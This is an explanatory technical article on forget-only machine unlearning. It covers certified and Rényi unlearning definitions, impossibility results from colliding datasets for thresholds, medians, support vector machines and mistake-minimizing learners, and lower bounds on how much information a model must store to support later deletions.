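# Machine unlearning with only the forget data: what can be guaranteed when retained data cannot be inspected

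## What does it mean to forget data when the rest of the training data is out of reach?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make a loss (a measure of error, added up over all the examples) as low as possible. All the examples shape the same parameters, and deleting a record from the dataset afterwards leaves those parameters unchanged. The sure way to remove the record's influence is to train a new model from scratch on the remaining data. For a large model that can take weeks and cost millions, so most research on unlearning looks for a faster and cheaper procedure that produces nearly the same model.

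Privacy law first motivated machine unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Researchers often read this right as covering trained models too, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes that reading as still up for debate. In one case, the US Federal Trade Commission went further and ordered a company to delete the models it had derived from the data of users who had closed their accounts (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021, *Remember What You Want to Forget*). In May 2026 the Delhi High Court held that the right to be forgotten is part of the fundamental right to privacy. That case concerned online court records, but *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (Mishra, 2026) reports that it has raised the question of whether AI systems must forget too.

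### Who lacks the data

Retraining needs the rest of the training data. Nearly all the faster methods need at least some of it too, as Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*. Many people who hold a model don't have its training data. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, give the usual reasons: another organisation trained the model, the developer deleted old data to save storage, or retention rules forbid keeping it. When retention rules are the reason, privacy rules can both lead to a deletion request and take away the data that retraining would need.

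Training data can go missing at the largest developers too. In a letter to the court hearing copyright claims over its training on books, OpenAI (2025) wrote that in July 2022 it had removed Books1 and Books2, two datasets used to train GPT-3, and had since recovered them.

People who download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, may never have had its training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing such models. The share of downloads that went to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Outside auditors mostly lack access too. Stanford University (2025) reported that IBM was the only company in an index of AI companies' transparency that gave outside parties such as auditors access to its training data.

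It may seem odd that someone who has lost the dataset still has the examples to delete, but usually the request brings them along. Sekhari and colleagues describe a developer who trains on four data points, keeps the model and a small summary, and throws the points away. Later the owner of one point asks for its deletion and hands it over. (The reverse case exists as well: *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* deals with organisations that erase the requested data at once and must unlearn without it.)

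### A model with one number

The learner is the training algorithm. The forget data, or forget set, are the training examples named in the deletion request, and the retained data, or retain set, are all the others. The retraining target is the model the learner would produce from scratch on the retained data alone. The unlearner is the algorithm that changes the trained model after the request arrives.

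In the forget-only setting, the unlearner gets the trained model and the forget data, and nothing else from training. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, apply this restriction strictly, excluding training logs, checkpoints (saved earlier versions of the model), gradients and summary statistics unless the model itself stores them.

A very small model shows what is missing. Let the model be a single number w, and let a training example be a pair (a, x) with loss a(w − x)²/2. This is the energy of a spring of stiffness a that is anchored at x and pulls w towards it. The forget example is (1, 3). There are two candidates for the retained data:

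- Retained set A is the single example (1, −1), a soft spring with a distant anchor.
- Retained set B is the single example (4, 0.5), a stiff spring with a near one.

Training sets w to the average of the anchors, weighted by stiffness. With set A that is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. With set B it is (3 + 4 × 0.5)/5, which is also 1. Someone who has the model w = 1 and the forget example (1, 3) therefore can't tell which dataset produced the model, even if they know the dataset had two examples. But retraining without the forget example gives −1 for A and 0.5 for B.

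We can still work out how hard the retained data pulls on w. At w = 1, the forget example pulls w upwards with a force of 1 × (3 − 1) = 2. Since w is at rest, the retained data must pull it downwards with a force of 2. We don't know the stiffness behind that downward force, which determines how far w moves once the forget example is removed.

A deterministic unlearner must return the same number in both cases. The midpoint, −0.25, minimizes the worst-case error and is off by 0.75 in either case. Radić and colleagues built a general impossibility proof on collisions of this kind.

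### Three goals that come apart

People who ask for unlearning may have different goals. The first is retrain equivalence, where the unlearned model should behave like the retraining target. The second is suppression, where the model should stop producing some specific knowledge, even if its parameters still encode it. The third is to leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. This third goal fails when there is retain-side drift, an unwanted change in behaviour on the retained data or related inputs.

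The one-number model shows that suppression, avoiding drift and matching retraining are different goals. Pushing w down to −10 raises the loss on the forget example from 2 to 84.5, which suppresses it thoroughly but leaves w far from either retraining target. Leaving w at 1 avoids drift but forgets nothing. Retraining on set A moves w from 1 to −1 and lowers the retained example's loss from 2 to 0. Since retraining can change behaviour on retained data, here for the better, an unlearner can't in general both match retraining and leave that behaviour exactly as it was.

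In large generative models, retraining without certain data is very different from suppressing the related output. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without any document containing a particular phone number may still generate that number, because it has learned from other phone numbers what they look like. They also cite CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still generate the character, who appeared in its training data only in people's personal photographs. In a third example, a model retrained without a person's records still reveals that person's health status, because a user's prompt supplies an address and some demographics and the model fills in the rest from similar people. In all of these cases retrain equivalence holds perfectly, but the person who made the request would still have grounds to complain.

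Commercial AI providers, by contrast, mostly suppress information without removing it. *When a Client Asks You to Correct What AI Says About Them*, a reputation manager's article for the Society for Computers & Law, reports that OpenAI's privacy portal accepts people's requests to remove information about themselves and handles them by suppressing outputs. Across providers, it finds, the fix is often a temporary block on one phrasing, and a new prompt can bring a similar claim back. Several of the lawyers and policy experts Mishra interviewed about the Delhi ruling thought that preventing disclosure was the realistic aim. That may satisfy some laws, but Bogen and colleagues think suppression would probably fall short where a statute calls for removing a piece of training data.

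The conflict between matching retraining and leaving the rest alone can be much sharper than in the one-number model. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) constructed a dataset in which every input contains an easy shortcut that always reveals the label. Each input also contains a second signal, which agrees with the label on the retained examples and contradicts it on the forget examples. They scaled the inputs so that the second signal cancels out over the full dataset, and a model trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. Retraining without the forget examples, however small their share of the data, produces a model that relies on the second signal and makes almost no use of the shortcut. To match retraining here, an unlearning algorithm would have to teach the model the second signal, which it had never learned. The exact cancellation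 is a deliberate worst case, so the result is little evidence of how often ordinary deletions behave like this.

In a more ordinary experiment from the same paper, Dolgova and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to remove 20% of an image classifier's training data, with the retained data also available to the unlearner. They then froze each model's internal features and trained a new final layer to recognise flowers. The retrained model reached 90.29% accuracy and the original model 89.71%. The unlearned models ranged from 89.69% down to 75.46%, so most of them had features that were less useful for this task than those of either the original or the retrained model. The 89.69% model's features were no closer to the retrained model's than the original's had been. Comparing only predictions can miss these differences, because two models may agree on every output but have different features,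 in which case a single further training step on the final layer can be enough to make their outputs differ.

### Certified unlearning

Of the three goals, only retrain equivalence has a standard formal definition. Certified unlearning comes with a proved bound on how well anyone could tell the resulting model apart from a retrained one. The version below comes from Sekhari and colleagues, who modelled it on differential privacy, a framework that limits how much any single record can affect a published result.

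Write S for the full dataset, U for the forget set and S∖U for the retained data. M is the model trained on S, and W is the retraining target. T(S) stands for any statistics kept from training, and in the forget-only setting it is empty. An unlearner satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning for requests of up to m examples if, for every dataset S, every such request U and every set E of possible models,

Pr[Unlearn(M, U, T(S)) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Unlearn(W, ∅, T(S∖U)) ∈ E] + δ

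and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped.

The inequality covers any property a model might have. If 10% of retrained models have the property, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, at most about 11% of unlearned models have it. At ε = δ = 0, retrained and unlearned models have identical distributions. The inequality must hold for every dataset, so a forget-only unlearner for the one-number model must satisfy it for both set A and set B to be certified, even if one is more common.

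The symbol ∅ on the right means an empty deletion request, so the retrained model also passes through the unlearner. Certificates usually depend on random noise, and this arrangement puts noise on both sides of the comparison. An earlier definition compared the unlearned model with the learner's raw output, so the learner itself had to be random. Every model then lost some accuracy, even if nobody asked for a deletion.

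Radić and colleagues use a variant, Rényi unlearning, which measures the gap by the Rényi divergence between two probability distributions P and Q:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log ∫ (dP/dQ)^α dQ, with α > 1

Here dP/dQ is the ratio of an outcome's likelihood under P to its likelihood under Q. The power α gives extra weight to outcomes that are much more likely under P than under Q, so a larger α makes the test stricter. A method satisfies (α, ε)-Rényi unlearning if, for every dataset and every allowed request, the divergence between the unlearned model and the retrained model (after its empty request) is at most ε in both directions.

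Suppose the one-number unlearner outputs −0.25 plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and adds the same noise to any model submitted with an empty request. Its divergence from either retraining target is α × 0.75²/(2σ²). Without noise, the divergence is infinite. With α = 2, reducing it to ε = 1 requires σ = 0.75, which is as large as the error the noise must mask.

A Rényi certificate converts into the older (ε, δ) kind. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) states that (α, ε)-Rényi unlearning implies (ε + log(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ)-unlearning for any δ between 0 and 1. With δ at one in 100,000, the conversion adds about 11.5 to ε when the order α is 2, which leaves almost no guarantee, but only about 0.12 when α is 101.

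Nothing so far requires the unlearned model to be useful. An unlearner that ignores its inputs and always returns w = 0 gives the same distribution on both sides of the inequality, so it passes with ε = δ = 0. Radić and colleagues rule out such unlearners with a utility condition on empty requests. When there is nothing to delete, the probability that the unlearner moves a model by more than a distance r must be at most Γ(r), where Γ never increases with r. The unlearner that always returns 0 fails any useful version of this condition because it always moves the retrained model from −1 to 0. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 does well, moving the one-number model by more than 0.4 with a probability below about 1.1%. With σ = 0.75, the amount required for the certificate above, the model moves by more than 0.75 about a third of the time.

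Sekhari and colleagues measure usefulness differently, by the loss on new data. Their deletion capacity is the largest number of examples an unlearner can delete while keeping the expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best achievable. Any model that predicts well overall meets this loss requirement, whereas the condition on empty requests, together with a small ε, ties the output to the retraining target. Neither condition concerns suppression, and a certified model may still produce the phone number if the retrained one would.

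### Four levels of access

What an unlearner can achieve depends heavily on what it can access, and papers that use similar terms often make different assumptions about this. Papers use both "zero-shot" and "source-free" for the forget-only setting, but some source-free methods also use substitute data. Four levels of access cover most of the literature.

- Model and forget data only. This is the forget-only setting, and in the one-number model it allows nothing better than −0.25.
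- Stored training statistics as well. For the one-number model a single extra number is enough, the total stiffness of all the examples. It is 2 with set A and 5 with set B. Subtract the forget example's 1 and the retained stiffness is 1 or 4. Dividing the known force of 2 by that gives the distance to move, and w lands exactly on −1 or on 0.5. Sekhari and colleagues give a similar case: if a model is the plain average of n points, anyone who knows n can subtract the deleted points and rescale, with ε = δ = 0. They want statistics whose size doesn't grow with the dataset. The definition itself sets no such limit, and *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that T(S) could be the entire dataset.
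- Surrogate data, meaning real or generated data used in place of the retained data. It might be public data, or new samples from the person making the request. If a surrogate suggests a retained stiffness of 3, the one-number unlearner moves to 0.33. That is off by only 0.17 if the truth is B. If the truth is A it is off by 1.33, which is worse than the blind guess of −0.25. Basaran and colleagues accordingly add more noise the further the surrogate distribution lies from the real one. Their proof takes that distance as known, and in practice it has to be estimated, which weakens the guarantee.
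- The retained data themselves. Retraining is then possible, and the only question is whether something cheaper comes close enough.

Many published methods work at the first level or close to it, and some report good results. Radić and colleagues don't dispute those results but attribute them to favourable circumstances: an easy request, a model that barely depends on the deleted examples, a stand-in for the retained data, or a definition of forgetting weaker than retrain equivalence.

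## Can the model and the forget data alone determine the retrained model?

The model and the forget data do not, in general, determine the retrained model. For several standard learners, Radić and colleagues proved that no forget-only unlearner can keep ε small on every dataset and still return useful models. The obstacle is the same as in the one-number model, where the same trained model and deletion were consistent with two different retrained models.

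### Shared-deletion examples

The proof starts from a group of datasets that only the deletion tells apart. Radić and colleagues call this a shared-deletion example. It consists of N datasets of equal size and one forget set U of at most m examples, and it must meet three conditions:

- Every one of the N datasets contains U.
- The learner returns the same model for all of them or, if it is randomized, the same distribution of models.
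- Without U, retraining takes the datasets to separate regions of the model space, E₁ to E_N. Any two regions are at least a distance Δ apart, and retraining on dataset i ends in E_i with a probability of at least 1 − κ.

For a deterministic learner, each region is a single point and κ is 0. Sets A and B from the one-number model meet the conditions with N = 2, m = 1 and Δ = 1.5.

For some learners, such as the plain average, the model, the forget data and the number of training points determine the retrained model exactly. Two datasets of equal size with the same average will therefore still share an average after the same points are deleted from both.

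*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) had already used colliding datasets for a different purpose, to examine developers' claims to have unlearned something. A neural network trains in small steps, each computed from a small batch of examples. Thudi and colleagues showed, on standard models and datasets, that a batch containing the forget example can be replaced by one without it that gives nearly the same step. A developer could thus leave the model untouched and present a training history in which the example never occurs. They concluded that a model's parameters can't prove that anyone unlearned anything, and that an auditor has to inspect the procedure.

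Radić and colleagues consider a developer who honestly wants to find the retraining target. A collision prevents this only if all the colliding datasets contain the forget data and the retrained models are far apart. The swapped batches don't establish either condition for neural networks.

### Why ε must be large

Let M be the model that all N datasets produce, and let W_i be the retrained model for dataset i. The unlearner receives M and the forget data U in every case, so its output always has the same distribution, T. Let Q_i be the distribution of W_i after an empty unlearning request. A certificate requires the divergence between T and every Q_i to be at most ε in both directions.

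Let r be a radius smaller than Δ/2, and let B_i be the set of all models within r of E_i. The regions E_i are at least Δ apart, so the sets B_i don't overlap. By the utility condition, an empty request moves a model by more than r with probability at most Γ(r), and the retraining target falls outside E_i with probability at most κ. So Q_i gives B_i probability at least 1 − u, where u = κ + Γ(r).

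We now need to turn a bound on divergence into a bound on probabilities. If D_α(P‖Q) ≤ ε, then every event E satisfies

P(E) ≤ e^(γε) · Q(E)^γ, with γ = (α − 1)/α

This follows because P(E) is the average under Q of the likelihood ratio dP/dQ, with outcomes outside E counted as zero. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, bounds P(E) by Q(E)^γ times a factor that depends only on the divergence and is at most e^(γε).

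Apply this to the event B_i, with Q_i in the role of P and T in the role of Q. Since Q_i(B_i) is at least 1 − u, T(B_i) must be at least e^(−ε)(1 − u)^(1/γ). That goes for all N regions. They don't overlap, and T has only a total probability of 1 to divide among them, so N · e^(−ε)(1 − u)^(1/γ) can't exceed 1. Taking logarithms gives

ε ≥ log N + (1/γ) log(1 − u)

The divergence in the opposite direction gives another bound. Q_i puts a probability of at most u outside B_i, so T can put at most e^(γε)u^γ there. But T can't lie mostly inside several separate regions at once. At least one of them receives no more than 1/N of its probability, which leaves (N − 1)/N or more outside. Hence e^(γε)u^γ must be at least (N − 1)/N, and

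ε ≥ (1/γ) log((N − 1)/N) − log u

Both inequalities hold whenever r < Δ/2 and 0 < u < 1, so we can pick the r that gives the largest bound.

With two datasets, α = 2 and u = 1%, the log N inequality requires an ε of at least 0.67, and the log u inequality requires at least 3.2. An unlearner that tosses a coin and returns one of the two retraining targets plus noise shows why these bounds differ. Every outcome is at least half as likely under T as under Q_i, so the divergence of Q_i from T is at most log 2, about 0.69. The divergence of T from Q_i is large, because half of the time the unlearner returns a model that retraining on the actual dataset would almost never produce. Adding more noise to empty requests raises u and relaxes both bounds, but makes the unlearner less useful.

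This argument does not depend on using Rényi divergence. Under the older (ε, δ) definition, the same counting with two datasets gives e^ε · u + δ ≥ 1/2. If u = 1% and δ is tiny, ε must be at least 3.9.

Exact collisions are rare for randomized learners, such as those that shuffle their data. Radić and colleagues therefore also prove a version for approximate collisions, in which the distributions of trained models differ by a divergence of at most δ_α. Running the same unlearner on both can't increase that difference. The N output distributions are no longer identical, but they stay within δ_α of each other. The proof then has to use the probability inequality twice, once to get from Q_i to the unlearner's output for dataset i and again to get from there to its output for dataset 1. The bounds become

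ε ≥ γ(log N − δ_α) + (1/γ) log(1 − u)

ε ≥ (1/γ²) log((N − 1)/N) − δ_α/γ − log u

This indirect route weakens the bound substantially at low orders. With two datasets, α = 2 and u = 1%, the bound from the log u inequality falls from 3.2 to 1.8 − 2δ_α, so it is vacuous once δ_α exceeds about 0.9. At α = 11 the bound is 3.8 − 1.1δ_α, so the loss is small if the collision is close.

### Thresholds, medians and support vector machines

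How bad the bound gets depends on Δ, which Radić and colleagues worked out for three textbook learners.

The threshold learner sorts whole numbers between −c and c into negatives on the left and positives on the right. It returns the midpoint between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. Take c = 10 and two datasets of three examples. Both have a negative at −10 and a positive at −9. The third example is another positive at −9 in the first dataset and a positive at 10 in the second. The learner returns −9.5 for both. Deleting one positive at −9 leaves a copy in the first dataset, so the retraining target is still −9.5. In the second dataset, the next positive is at 10, so the target moves to 0. The two targets differ by 9.5, or c − ½ in general, which is half the width of the range in which the threshold can lie. Radić and colleagues show that no pair of colliding datasets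 has a larger difference.

The problem can be worse for medians. The datasets −c, −c, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, c, c both have a median of 0, but removing two zeros from each changes the medians to −c and c, the opposite ends of the possible range. This also happens in large datasets. If 500,000 values are at −c and 500,001 are at 0, deleting two zeros moves the median from 0 to −c. A single deletion can make the retrained medians differ by at most c, and datasets of even size need three deletions to reach a difference of 2c.

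For the support vector machine there is no limit. This learner finds a linear boundary between two classes that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. In the hard-margin version through the origin, it returns the shortest weight vector w for which every example x with label y (+1 or −1) satisfies y⟨w, x⟩ ≥ 1. Let the forget example be the point (ρ, 0) with label +1, where ρ is a small positive number. There are two candidates for the retained data:

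- (ρ, ρ) with label +1 and (−ρ, −ρ) with label −1
- (ρ, −ρ) with label +1 and (−ρ, ρ) with label −1

With either candidate, the forget example requires the first coordinate of w to be at least 1/ρ. The vector (1/ρ, 0) achieves this and satisfies the other examples, so it is the trained model in both cases. Without the forget example, the learner returns (1/(2ρ), 1/(2ρ)) for one candidate and (1/(2ρ), −1/(2ρ)) for the other. These two models are 1/ρ apart, and we can make that distance as large as we like by choosing a small enough ρ.

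At ρ = 0.5, the common model is (2, 0), the retraining targets are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and Δ is 2. The decision boundaries of the two retrained classifiers are perpendicular, so the classifiers give opposite labels to half the plane.

Suppose the unlearner answers an empty request by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d coordinates. For r above σ√d, the utility condition then holds with Γ(r) = exp(−(r − σ√d)²/(2σ²)). Radić and colleagues put this into the log u inequality with N = 2 and r = Δ/4, which gives, for Δ above 4σ√d,

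ε ≥ (Δ/4 − σ√d)²/(2σ²) − (log 2)/γ

For d = 2, σ = 0.1 and α = 2, ε must be at least about 5.0 when the separation is 2, and at least about 35.5 when it is 4, which corresponds to ρ = 0.25. An ε of 5.0 is already a very weak guarantee, because the probability inequality then puts no limit on how often unlearned models have a given property if more than about 0.7% of retrained models have it.

The formula gives a weaker lower bound on ε than it could, because r = Δ/4 is convenient but not optimal. As r approaches Δ/2, the same inequality gives a lower bound of 35.5 at a separation of 2. An unlearner that returns the midpoint (1, 0) plus the same noise has a divergence of exactly 100 from either target, so the best achievable ε for this pair of datasets is between 35.5 and 100. Since ρ can shrink further, no finite ε holds for all datasets, even for requests to delete a single example.

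Part of this is due to scale, because weight vectors grow as the examples move closer to the boundary. If the learner returns only the direction of w, the separation in the same construction is √2, however small ρ is. With the same noise, ε must still rise to about 14.6.

### Learners that minimize mistakes

These three results concern particular learners and might not hold for others. Radić and colleagues prove a broader result for empirical risk minimizers, which here means learners that choose, from a fixed collection of classifiers called the hypothesis class, one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. The result applies whenever the hypothesis class has a finite teaching dimension.

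*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) introduced the teaching dimension. A teaching set for a classifier is a set of labelled examples that no other classifier in the class fits. The teaching dimension τ is the size of the smallest teaching set for the classifier that needs the most examples. For rectangles on a two-dimensional grid, τ is 6. The teacher shows two opposite corners as positive examples and one negative example just outside each of the four sides. In d dimensions, τ is 2 + 2d.

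Given such a class and any N different classifiers h₁ to h_N from it, one can build N datasets that produce the same model, and whose retraining targets after a common deletion are exactly h₁ to h_N. The construction uses repetition:

1. Pick any classifier h₀ from the class, with a teaching set T₀ of at most τ examples. The forget set U consists of τ + 1 copies of T₀.
2. The retained data for dataset i are a teaching set R_i for h_i, also of at most τ examples.
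3. On the full dataset, h₀ makes no mistakes on U and at most τ on R_i. Any other classifier gets at least one example wrong in every copy of T₀, so it makes at least τ + 1 mistakes. The learner must return h₀, whatever R_i is.
4. After the deletion only R_i is left. Only h_i fits it perfectly, so the learner must return h_i.

For example, in a class of thresholds on whole numbers, each classifier labels every number from its boundary upwards as positive, so a negative just below the boundary and a positive at it are enough to identify the classifier. Let h₀ have its boundary at 5, and let U be three copies of its teaching set, a negative at 4 and a positive at 5. If the retained data are a negative at 1 and a positive at 2, the boundary at 5 makes one mistake on the combined data, and every other boundary makes at least three. The same is true if the retained data are a negative at 8 and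 a positive at 9. Training with U therefore puts the boundary at 5 in both cases, but retraining without U moves it to 2 in the first case and 9 in the second.

Ties never arise in this construction, so the result holds for every learner that minimizes mistakes, however it breaks ties. N can be as large as the class, so by the log N inequality, a large class can force ε up to roughly the logarithm of its size, even if the unlearner randomizes among all the targets.

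The requests are extreme, however. The forget set must be large enough to override the retained data, so it always makes up more than half of the dataset. In the threshold example it is six of eight examples, and for rectangles in the plane it can be 42 of 48. The result shows how widespread the problem is among learners, but it is weak evidence about small deletions from large datasets. The median and the support vector machine are better evidence for such deletions.

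A high teaching dimension offers little protection. Goldman and Kearns describe a class with one classifier that labels every input positive and, for each input, another that labels only that input negative. To teach the all-positive classifier, the teacher has to show every input, but each of the others needs just one example, its own negative input. Two copies of one such example as the forget set and one copy of another as the retained data are enough for a collision.

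The general result doesn't apply to classes with no finite teaching dimension, such as thresholds on the real line, where no finite list of examples determines the boundary exactly. It doesn't apply to linear classifiers with real-valued inputs either, but the support vector machine shows that the obstacle can persist there.

### Which cases remain open

In the abstract of their ICML 2026 paper, Radić and colleagues write that forget-only unlearning is "not uniformly possible". They refute a single ε that covers every dataset and every request. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes this uniform guarantee from one for a fixed dataset and a fixed forget set, which can hold even where the uniform guarantee fails. In the threshold example, an unlearner that leaves the model at −9.5 matches retraining perfectly on the dataset with the spare copy. It does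 the same on the other dataset, where it is off by 9.5, and nobody holding only the model and the forget data can tell which case they are in. A guarantee for one dataset may therefore be true, but checking it takes information from outside the forget-only setting.

The bound also depends on the learner. A learner that encodes its whole training set in the model never produces a collision, and its unlearner can retrain. *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms* (Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists keeping the dataset as the trivial solution, although its lower bounds on storage depend on the hypothesis class and not on the learner. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) derives a separate impossibility result from the order in which a model saw its training data, so a learner without collisions may still face a different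 obstacle.

Deletions often move the median less in real datasets than in the constructed ones, because a median jumps only if few values are close to the middle. In *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) considered n independent draws from a smooth distribution whose density at its median is f. They found that the largest shift any m additional points could cause is, on average, of the order of m/(nf). For a million values spread evenly between 0 and 1, ten deletions would move the median by about 0.00001. An unlearner could keep such a median unchanged and add a little noise. But to know how much noise is enough, it needs the gaps between the retained values near the middle, and Heinzler and colleagues assume the unlearner has all the retained data. Someone with only the median and the forget data would have to assume the values are evenly spread, without being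 able to check.

The difficulty of unlearning also depends on which data must be forgotten. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes forget data that come from the same distribution as the remaining data from forget data that don't. As Radić and colleagues summarize its findings, simple certified procedures do well on typical examples, while removing unusual ones can be harder than retraining in some regimes. But the comparison includes retraining, which requires the retained data, so the findings are evidence about which requests are easy, not about whether easy requests can be handled without retained data.

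Collisions matter less for learners that depend very little on any few examples, which differential privacy can guarantee for any m examples. The retraining distributions for colliding datasets then stay close to the distribution they started from, and therefore to each other, so they can't concentrate in separate regions. Sekhari and colleagues point out that such a learner has in effect unlearned any m examples in advance, so the model needs no update. The drawback is lower accuracy, because the training noise has to cover the worst possible dataset, which Heinzler and colleagues regard as often excessive. An ordinary learner may be just as stable on the data it happened to see, but its owner can't issue a certificate without a proof.

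People who don't need retrain equivalence have other options. One is suppression, to which the theorem doesn't apply because an unlearner can raise the loss on a forget example without knowing what model retraining would produce. Another is to relax the comparison with retraining. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, object that the standard definition guards against an attacker who can recover all the remaining training data as well as the unlearned model. Under their alternative, what the attacker can learn depends on what the system stores, so storing less makes the goal easier to reach. They give an exact algorithm for linear classification, the same task on which the support vector machine fails the stricter standard. The algorithm selects which examples the system uses during training, so it can't help someone who receives a finished model.

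Radić and colleagues leave the size of the bound for modern neural networks as an open problem. Without knowing that size, we can't tell whether a forget-only method fails on a large network because the model lacks the necessary information or because the method doesn't use it.

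## How much must a trained model store to support later deletions?

Forget-only unlearning fails on colliding datasets because the learner discards information that determines the retrained model. Storing the whole dataset in the model avoids this, but storing less may be enough. Radić and colleagues derived a lower bound on how much information a model must keep.

They measure this by the mutual information between the trained model M and the dataset S. Entropy, H(S), is the uncertainty about S in bits, so a choice among eight equally likely datasets has an entropy of 3. H(S | M) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the model. The mutual information is the difference:

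I(M; S) = H(S) − H(S | M)

This requires a probability distribution over datasets, and Radić and colleagues choose one that makes the bound large. They can do this because a certificate must hold for every dataset, but the result may not describe typical data.

In the one-number model, suppose the forget example comes with set A or set B with equal probability, so the dataset has 1 bit of entropy. Both sets give the same model, so the mutual information I(M; S) is 0. An unlearner would need the missing bit to tell the two retraining targets apart.

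A model file can be huge and still contain little information about the training data. But the mutual information between the model and the data can't exceed the size of the file in bits, so a lower bound on the mutual information is also a lower bound on the file size.

### Counting only new information

There are K possible requests, U₁ to U_K, and W_i is the retraining target for request i. Only one request may ever arrive, but nobody knows which one at training time, so the model must contain enough information for all of them.

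The requests and targets all come from S, so M can't contain more information about them than it does about S. The chain rule for mutual information splits the total into one term per request. Term i counts only what M adds about W_i for someone who already has request i and all the earlier requests and targets. The unlearner computes its output V_i from M and U_i alone, so V_i can't add more than M does. This gives

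I(M; S) ≥ Σ I(W_i; V_i | W₁, …, W_{i−1}, U₁, …, U_i)

The order serves only to avoid counting the same information twice. Each request applies to the original model, and the inequality holds for any order.

For an exact unlearner, V_i equals W_i, and term i is just the remaining entropy of W_i. For an approximate one, we have to subtract the uncertainty about W_i that V_i leaves open. Fano's inequality limits this uncertainty. Suppose W_i has q possible values, and V_i is wrong with a probability of at most β, where β is no larger than 1 − 1/q. It takes at most h(β) = −β log β − (1 − β) log(1 − β) bits on average to say whether V_i is right. In the cases where it is wrong, it takes at most log(q − 1) more bits to pick out the correct value. The bound becomes

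I(M; S) ≥ Σ [H(W_i | W₁, …, W_{i−1}, U₁, …, U_i) − h(β) − β log(q − 1)]

The certificate determines β. For discrete models, the utility condition ensures that an empty request changes the model with probability at most η. The probability inequality from the impossibility proof then gives β = e^(γε)η^γ for a deterministic learner, with γ = (α − 1)/α as before.

A request that reveals nothing new still adds a penalty, so it pays to choose a small family of requests with very different targets.

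### A threshold that needs 500 bits

The threshold learner in this case works on the whole numbers from 1 to N and returns the leftmost positive example. For n = 100 examples, N = 102,400 and up to 50 deletions, Radić and colleagues divide the range into 100 bins of 1,024 numbers and place one example at a random position in each. Examples x₁ to x₄₉ are negative and x₅₀ to x₁₀₀ are positive, so the learner returns x₅₀. Its bin is known in advance and its position within the bin is random, so the output carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

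Request i deletes the first i positive examples, plus 50 − i negative ones so that every request deletes 50 examples. Retraining then returns x₅₀₊ᵢ. The deleted examples include all the earlier targets, x₅₁ to x₄₉₊ᵢ, but these do not reveal where x₅₀₊ᵢ lies in its bin. Each of the 50 requests therefore adds 10 bits, so exact recovery needs at least 500 bits, half of the 1,000 bits of entropy in the whole dataset.

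Allowing some error reduces the required storage only slightly. With α = 2, ε = 1 and η = 0.0001, β is about 1.6% and the penalty is 0.29 bits per request, which lowers the bound to 486 bits. The bound disappears only when ε reaches about 9.2, where the certificate provides almost no guarantee.

These 500 bits can't fit in the threshold, which has 102,401 possible values and so holds at most 17 bits. The learner would have to output more than a threshold. Deleting half the dataset is an extreme request, but the storage required is proportional to the number of deletions allowed, and even a limit of five requires 50 bits.

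### Outputs that carry no information at all

Radić and colleagues apply the same bound to three other learners. The sizes below are examples for their formulas.

| Learner | Example | Information in the ordinary output | Minimum for exact unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 100 examples, range of 102,400, up to 50 deletions | 10 bits | 500 bits |
| Coordinate PCA | 100 examples, 102,400 coordinates, up to 50 deletions | 10 bits | 500 bits |
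| Ridge regression | 800 examples, 200 categories, one deletion | 0 bits | 158.5 bits |
| Factorized matrix completion | 20 measurements of a 10 × 10 matrix, one deletion | 0 bits | 21.8 bits |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which data vary most. The version here returns the coordinate axis with the largest sum of squares. Each example lies along a random axis from its own block of 1,024 axes, and no two examples have the same length, so the output is the axis of the longest example. Deleting the longest examples reveals the axis of the longest one left, just as deleting positives reveals the next threshold.

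Ridge regression fits a linear model with a penalty λ on large coefficients. Here every input is one of 200 categories, so the model has one coefficient per category, equal to the sum of the category's labels divided by the sum of λ and its number of examples. In the construction, every category has equally many +1 and −1 labels, so every coefficient is zero on every dataset. The datasets differ in how many examples each category has. The categories come in pairs, and each pair splits eight examples between its two categories, with the first getting two, four or six at random.

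Deleting one positive example from the first category of a pair changes the sum of that category's labels to −1 and leaves one, three or five examples. With λ = 1, the retrained coefficient is −1/2, −1/4 or −1/6. As in the one-number model, the pulls cancel in the original training, so the output doesn't depend on the stiffness, which here is the number of examples plus λ. Each of the 100 pairs therefore requires log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of storage.

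This example needs only single deletions, so it is more relevant to ordinary requests than the threshold example. But it depends on the labels balancing exactly, because otherwise a coefficient would usually carry some information about the number of examples. The missing information is also mundane, since the number of examples in each category would be enough.

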